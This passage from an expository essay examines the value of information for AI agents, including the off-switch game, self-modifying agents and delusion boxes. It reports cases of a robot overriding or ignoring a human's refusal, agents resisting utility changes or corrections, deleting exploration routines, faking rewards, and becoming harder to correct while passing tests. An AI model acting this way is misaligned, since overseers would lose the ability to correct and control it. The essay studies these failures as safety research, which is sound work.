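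The clock example depends on a disputed principle about margins of error in perception. *The Value of Biased Information* (Das 2023) gets a similar result without that principle. Someone is about to enter a room and look at and smell a wall. She is 99% sure that the wall is red and made of sandalwood. She gives a 0.5% probability to its being white sandalwood under red light, and 0.5% to its being red but made of ordinary wood scented with sandalwood perfume. Das assumes that people can learn facts about the world by perceiving them, not merely facts about how things seem, and that they learn only truths.

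If the wall is red sandalwood, as she expects, she learns both facts and becomes certain. If it is white, she learns nothing by sight, but she smells that it is sandalwood. This rules out ordinary wood, so her confidence that the wall is red sandalwood rises to 0.99/0.995, or about 99.5%. It rises by the same amount if the wood is ordinary. She therefore knows beforehand that she will become more confident, whatever the truth is. Suppose she must choose between a bet that pays 1 if the wall is red sandalwood and a sure 0.9925. She now prefers the sure payment, but after looking she will always take the bet. She now values the bet at 0.99, so she values looking at 0.99 − 0.9925 = −0.0025.

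Das proves that the same problem arises whenever an agent can foresee that an inquiry will raise its confidence in some claim. The agent will reject a bet on the claim now but accept it after the inquiry, if the bet's price is between the agent's present confidence and the lowest confidence it might have afterward.

Good's defenders could reply in several ways, and Das sees a problem with each. The philosopher Kevin Dorst holds that, of any two things an agent might learn, either one implies the other or they cannot both be true. "The wall is red" and "the wall is sandalwood" break this rule. Das objects that sight and smell can fail independently, and sees no reason why a failure of one should change what the agent learns from the other. A defender could also limit evidence to how things seem. The wall was certain to look red and smell of sandalwood, so the agent would learn nothing and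 her confidence would stay at 99%. But then, according to Das, people could be confident about the outside world only if they had thought illusions unlikely before they had any experience, and it is unclear what could justify that. A defender who instead gives up conditioning faces much the same skeptical worry.

### The off-switch game

One proposal for keeping machines under human control relies on the value of information. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, a robot's goal is to satisfy a human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of zero, or propose the act and let the human approve it or switch the robot off. This design makes the human's use of the switch relevant to the robot's goal, unlike the designs that fix the button in the planning model.

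Suppose the act is worth 10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot defers, the human allows the act only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If c is the robot's probability that the act is good, and c is at least one half, deferring is worth 10 × (1 − c) more than acting at once. This advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident that the act is good, and is zero when the robot is certain.

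| Robot's probability that the act is good | Act at once | Defer | Defer, if the human's answer misleads 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5.8 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8.8 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.7 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.8 |

The last column illustrates one of the objections in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025). The original theorem assumes that the human approves exactly those acts that are good for her. Neth points out that the robot may mishear her, and that people lie about their preferences, sometimes even to themselves. If the answer is misleading with probability ε, deferring beats acting in this example only when ε is less than 1 − c. The robot will therefore act without asking if it thinks the human is more likely to give a misleading answer than the robot is to be wrong about the act.

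In Neth's example, a robot called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for a woman called Alice. Rob thinks her utility from the booking is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking outright is worth 40, and deferring to a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If Alice errs about 1.2% of the time, the advantage of deferring disappears.

Rob can refuse to defer and still satisfy all of Good's assumptions, because deferring requires Rob to obey Alice's answer as well as learn it. If Rob could hear the answer and then choose freely, listening would never have a negative value. But with an error rate of 2%, Rob would book the hotel even after Alice said no, since the chance that she really wants it would still be about 16% and she would have far more to gain than to lose. Neth calls a robot that listens and then ignores the answer "cold comfort".

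Neth's other objection is that Rob may not value learning. Designers might want a robot that is cautious about risk or uses imprecise probabilities, and such agents sometimes refuse free evidence. Exact conditioning is also computationally intractable in general, so a real machine could at best approximate it, and if Rob knows this, he is in Ann's position.

Neth agrees that a robot can reasonably overrule someone who is probably mistaken, provided its initial beliefs are reasonable. But the game was meant to spare designers from having to write down exactly what people want, and getting the robot's initial beliefs about their wishes right is presumably just as hard. Designers could make the robot certain that people never mislead it, but it would then deal badly with real people. Neth also rejects the reply that failures to defer would be too rare to matter. Misleading answers are common,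 and a single failure could be irreversible, for example if a robot carried out a climate plan that permanently turned the sky orange.

Neth sets aside the possibility that Rob's proposals change what Alice wants. If Rob knows about this influence, Rob may have a reason to make her easier to please. Treating her preferences as exogenous would remove that reason, but it could leave Rob in the position of the matching agent. If Alice came to like expensive hotels only because Rob kept booking them, Rob would take her approval as evidence that she had always liked them.

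## Whether an agent would rewrite itself to keep its beliefs

An agent that can edit its own code can stop learning more permanently than by looking away from a barometer. It might edit its code to protect its present opinion, such as a 0.3 chance of rain. It might instead protect its prior and its updating rule, which together will turn that 0.3 into 0.9 if the barometer's needle drops. Or it might protect a habit of planning as if some variable were exogenous, like the errand robot's do(rain = no). An agent can't protect both its opinion and its updating rule, because the rule will change the opinion whenever relevant evidence arrives.

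### What an agent would keep

An agent considering a change to its code can judge the change only by its current model. A machine with the walker's barometer and payoffs expects to earn 82.5 a day if it keeps its updating rule, and 70 if it freezes the chance of rain at 0.3 and always leaves the umbrella at home. It expects 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 60 = 47.5 from a rule that reversed the barometer's readings. So it keeps its current rule and continues to update its estimate of the chance of rain.

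The same reasoning preserves a bad prior. In the matching game, the agent that has settled on guessing 0 would refuse to add the hypothesis that X follows its guesses. It is certain that this hypothesis is false, so it expects that a later self who took the idea seriously would waste rounds on guessing 1, earning 0.2 a round instead of 0.4. It refuses even though testing the hypothesis could have shown it how to earn 0.8. It goes on learning, but only about the hypotheses it started with.

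The errand robot judges changes to its code by a planning model in which it never rains, so leaving the umbrella is worth 100 every day. If it deleted do(rain = no), its later self would carry the umbrella whenever the needle was low, which the robot values at 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 100 = 90 a day. It would therefore give up as much as 10 a day to keep the intervention. This result depends on the robot judging changes to its code with a model that contains the intervention. If its designers had applied the intervention only to errands and let the robot judge such changes with its predictive model, it would expect 70 a day with the intervention and 82.5 without it, and would delete it.

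It is harder to find a reason for freezing an opinion. Freezing can help when evidence has negative value, but even then it is a clumsy remedy, because the agent could change how it chooses instead. An evidential agent facing Newcomb's problem could rewrite the code that chooses boxes and leave its beliefs about their contents alone. An agent that wants its later self to ignore a coin could likewise settle in advance what that later self will make. A frozen opinion would also mislead the agent in every other decision that depended on it.

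An agent that is merely indifferent to some evidence might still stop updating on it to save money. For example, the errand robot would delete the step that reads the barometer if that step used electricity and nobody rewarded the robot for forecasting.

### Three ways to value a changed self

These arguments assume that the agent judges the future by its present goals and foresees how it would act after changing itself. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved what happens when an agent meets both conditions and when it doesn't. They compared three kinds of agent, each of which chooses at every step both an action in the world and the policy or utility function it will use at the next step.

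| Agent | Utility function it judges the future by | Policy it expects to follow | Attitude to self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future one | Present or future | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present one | Its future one | Makes only harmless changes |

"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" gives the example of a chess-playing agent that finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent makes the replacement because it evaluates the future with its future utility function, which would always return 1. An ignorant agent doesn't realize that the change will affect how it plays, so it may or may not make it, and it may damage its own circuits for the same reason. A realistic agent sees that its later self would stop trying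 to win, so it leaves the function alone. The paper proves that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by its original utility function in the situations it actually reaches.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) showed that, under some usual assumptions, an agent offered the chance to change its utility function would decline. The proof established only that some optimal policy makes no changes. Everitt and colleagues extended the conclusion to all optimal policies, so it holds however the agent breaks ties.

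A policy in this framework takes the agent's whole history of actions and observations as input, so ordinary learning happens within a single policy and doesn't count as self-modification. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) similarly treats changes to the agent's probabilities as part of the agent's definition rather than as acts it chooses to gain utility. An agent would have to adopt a policy that ignored part of its history to freeze an opinion. The theorem implies that a realistic agent would do this only if it expected to lose nothing by it.

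However, Everitt and colleagues let the agent change its policy or its utility function, never its beliefs directly. They also assume that the agent's probabilities for the next observation depend on what it has done in the world but not on how it has modified itself. They call this mainly a technical assumption, but it excludes a Newcomb predictor who reads the agent's code, and so excludes the cases where an agent has the best reason to bind itself. The theorem also evaluates success using the agent's own beliefs, and uses the same probabilities for forecasting and planning. It therefore doesn't protect against a false belief that a variable is exogenous, and it doesn't apply to agents with a separate planning model.

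The theorem also doesn't cover many real learning systems. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), model-free agents don't evaluate future scenarios by their current utility function, and off-policy agents, such as Q-learners, don't predict how a modification would affect their later policy. The argument can also fail if the reward function itself rewards changes, a particular risk when the agent has learned that function.

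Everitt and colleagues warn that even realistic agents may interfere with their own learning in two ways. If designers want an agent's utility function to change as it learns, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning, because it judges the change by its current function. It may also remove any routine that makes it explore. Suppose the matching agent's designers had made it guess at random in one round out of ten. Once it had settled on guessing 0, it would value a random guess at 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, compared with 0.4 for guessing 0. It would therefore delete the routine and lose the variation it needs to discover that its guesses matter.

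### Agents that choose slightly badly

The theorem assumes that the agent always picks the best act by its own lights. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relax this. Their agent's choices may fall short of the best by up to ε in expected value. It discounts the future by a factor γ per step, so a loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start. An agent that tolerates a loss of ε now can therefore accept changes that will cost its later self as much as

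min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ)),

where the second term is the most utility available from any step onward. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss is about 0.1 at step 23, about 1 at step 45, and the full 10 by step 67.

Such an agent could freeze its beliefs almost by accident. If the walker's payoffs were divided by 100, it would lose 0.125 a day by ignoring the barometer. If it arranged today to ignore the barometer forever, starting in 46 days, its discounted loss would be 0.9⁴⁶ × 1.25, or about 0.0098. This is within its tolerance, although its later self would lose 1.25.

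Wrong beliefs have a different effect in these theorems. An agent that always chooses perfectly, but whose probabilities for each observation may be off by as much as 0.01, can lose up to about 1.65 with the same discounting, and this limit doesn't grow with time. The agent never makes a change that looks worse according to its nearly correct model. The limit doesn't protect the matching agent, whose model is far from correct. When that agent guesses 1 in the game with 80% matches, it puts the probability of a 1 at 0.2 instead of 0.8, and for an error that large the limit exceeds the total utility available.

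These figures are all worst cases. Tětek and colleagues proved that some agents come close to them, but don't claim that every such agent would.

### The delusion box

An agent can also change the evidence that reaches it without changing its code. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box" between an agent and the world. The agent can program the box to replace any observation with another before it arrives. They ask what four kinds of learning agent would do with the box, and call their answers "statements" and "arguments" because few of them are full proofs.

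A reinforcement-learning agent sets the box to report the maximum reward forever. If it would otherwise expect an average reward of 0.5, it does this by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. A goal-seeking agent has a goal defined by its observations, so it makes the box produce the shortest series of observations that satisfies the goal. A prediction-seeking agent, which gains utility whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, makes the box produce a sequence simple enough to predict every time.

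The knowledge-seeking agent gains utility by ruling out hypotheses about its environment, so it learns most when an observation surprises it. Once it knows that the box exists, it can't learn anything about the world beyond the box from a stream it programmed itself. Ring and Orseau therefore argue that it would not use the box consistently. Their argument covers a version of this agent that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

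The prediction-seeker comes closest to an agent that wants to keep its beliefs, because it blinds itself to the world so that nothing will contradict its predictions. But it does so because its utility function rewards correct predictions for their own sake, whereas the walker values accurate beliefs only because they help it stay dry. The reinforcement learner can falsify the reward and let all other information through, so it doesn't need to blind itself.

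Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code, and add an agent that values only the survival of its original program. Suppose the environment deletes this program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. The agent will eventually stop taking that action, so it will never find out if the danger later passes. It gives up this evidence because getting it would mean risking being rewritten.

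### Evidence about the agent's own values

Some designers want an agent to learn its values from people. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows how such an agent can come to avoid learning them. In an example taken from a comedy sketch, an agent thinks cake and death are equally likely to be the right thing to value. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which is right.

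A badly designed agent uses its present, divided values to judge what its later self will do. If it asks, it expects to bake one cake half the time and cause three deaths half the time. It gives each result half weight, so asking is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 = 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. If it judged each act by the values it would hold when it acts, asking would be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and it would ask.

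That correction isn't enough if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it has worked out that the programmers will say "cake". Asking is now worth 1, because it will bake one cake and value it fully. Not asking is still worth 1.5, because its values stay evenly divided until somebody answers. The agent therefore prefers not to ask, even though it already knows what the answer would be. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would prefer to ask, and would sacrifice something to do so.

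Armstrong's remedy is a rule called "conservation of expected ethics", under which no action may change, on average, the probability the agent assigns to any set of values being correct. An agent that expects to hear "cake" must therefore already value cake.

The rule also has to hold given any further fact. Suppose the agent can make either three cakes or one death, or else one cake or three deaths, and will learn which before it acts. It expects a utility of 1.5 from making whichever is easier. If it is about to hear that the harder one is right, it expects only 1, so it would rather not listen. The simpler rule wouldn't forbid this news, because the agent's average probabilities for cake and death would stay at one half each.

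The full rule in effect makes the correct values exogenous. The agent can discover them but can't influence them by choosing whom to ask or when, so it listens for the reasons given in Good's theorem. Here, treating a variable as exogenous removes a motive for avoiding evidence. Armstrong derives the rule from examples and argument, but doesn't know how to build an agent that follows it.

Armstrong does prove a theorem about a cruder design, which extends utility indifference to changes of values. Under this design, an agent that receives a signal to replace its utility function u with v pursues u fully until the signal and v fully afterward, and it gains nothing by blocking or hastening the change. Before the signal, it also gives no weight to v, so an agent that makes paperclips today and will make staples tomorrow would wreck the staple factory to get one extra paperclip.

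### Improvements that undermine learning

An agent may also lose the ability to learn while trying to improve itself. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies agents that accept a change when they can prove, from limited evidence, that it immediately raises their utility. The paper describes a "utility-learning tension" between what makes a change attractive to these agents and what makes learning possible.

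Their main theorem uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of how flexible a set of hypotheses is. It is the largest number of points that the hypotheses can sort into two groups in every possible way. Let G be the union of all the sets of hypotheses that the agent could reach by its own way of modifying itself. If the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the agent can learn from G to any desired accuracy, with an amount of data that doesn't depend on the distribution, if and only if

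VC(G) ≤ K for some finite K.

For example, an agent might classify points on a line by the sign of a polynomial. Polynomials of degree at most d have VC dimension d + 1. Each increase in the maximum degree lets the agent fit its existing data at least as well, so it may keep accepting increases. If nothing caps the degree, the union of the hypothesis sets it can reach has infinite VC dimension, and no finite amount of data is enough to guarantee learning for every distribution. Capping the dimension of each set separately wouldn't help, because even sets with one hypothesis each can have a union of infinite dimension.

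The theorem alone doesn't show that any agent would cross this boundary. To show that some would, Wang and colleagues also assume that the agent can always switch to a more flexible set of hypotheses that fits no worse, and that its utility function directly rewards flexibility. As a safeguard, they propose allowing a change only if it passes two tests. It must improve performance on separate validation data by a set margin, and the new hypotheses must belong to a family of limited dimension that the designers fixed before seeing those data. The guarantee fails if the agent can edit the tests.

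This agent ends up with so many hypotheses that its evidence can no longer narrow them down reliably, which is different from protecting an opinion. It also considers only the immediate gain from a change, while the realistic agent would weigh that gain against later losses from poor learning. The results are all theorems, with no experiments, and an agent can lose a worst-case guarantee without failing in practice. Large neural networks often predict far better than such guarantees suggest.

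In the position paper *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that an agent may gain utility by making itself less responsive to human correction, while still behaving acceptably in tests. The agent could drop the concepts it needs to understand a correction, give corrections less weight when it updates, or reject any later change that would make it responsive again. They want designers to preserve "teachability", the capacity to take in corrections after any permitted self-modification.

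The argument is most convincing for corrections that would change an agent's goals, which a realistic agent has reason to resist. A correction that only reports a fact is more like a reading of the barometer, and an agent that blocked it would expect to do worse. But both kinds of correction may arrive through the same channel, and an agent that closed that channel to protect its goals would also lose the facts.

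The position paper includes a small experiment on an artificial classification task. One learner stopped training at a fixed limit, and another trained for 2.4 times as long. They reached almost the same accuracy, 91.7% and 91.5%. After identical corrective training, performance on fresh correction data rose by 0.0050 for the first learner and 0.0044 for the second. The difference is small compared with the reported spreads of 0.0039 and 0.0033. Neither learner modified itself, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent would choose to become harder to correct.

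### Whether partial agency lasts

*Partial Agency* (Demski, 2019) asks whether an agent that pursues its goals through only some of its channels of influence would stay that way. Such an agent might leave its off switch working even when it could disable it. Accurate belief also depends on partial agency, since a good forecaster adjusts its forecasts to fit the world rather than the reverse. The puzzle is that an agent using every channel could apparently always do better, so any process that rewards success should eventually produce one.

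Demski tentatively argues that ordinary training favors partial agency. Suppose a network answers a series of questions and can make the next question easier by answering the current one slightly worse. Say, as an invented example, that this manipulation loses 1 point on the current answer and gains 5 on the next. Every part of the network that exploits the easier question shares in the 5 points, including parts that had no role in the manipulation. Those parts finish a point ahead of the parts that did the manipulating, so training strengthens them until the manipulation disappears. On this account, designers should look for training that never rewards the unwanted channel, rather than balance a full agent's incentives until it is indifferent.

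Demski calls these "very rough intuitions", and commenters raised several objections. Training might produce a system whose goal is a low error score in the computer's memory, and a capable enough system could overwrite that score. Full agency might also be simpler than partial agency, in which case training would find it first. Another commenter argued that a system that can reason about its situation and is trying to maximize a simple function of the world's whole history would work out what it was missing and move toward full agency. Demski agrees that a very intelligent agent could change the rules of the game, and claims only that training can favor partial agency while those rules hold.
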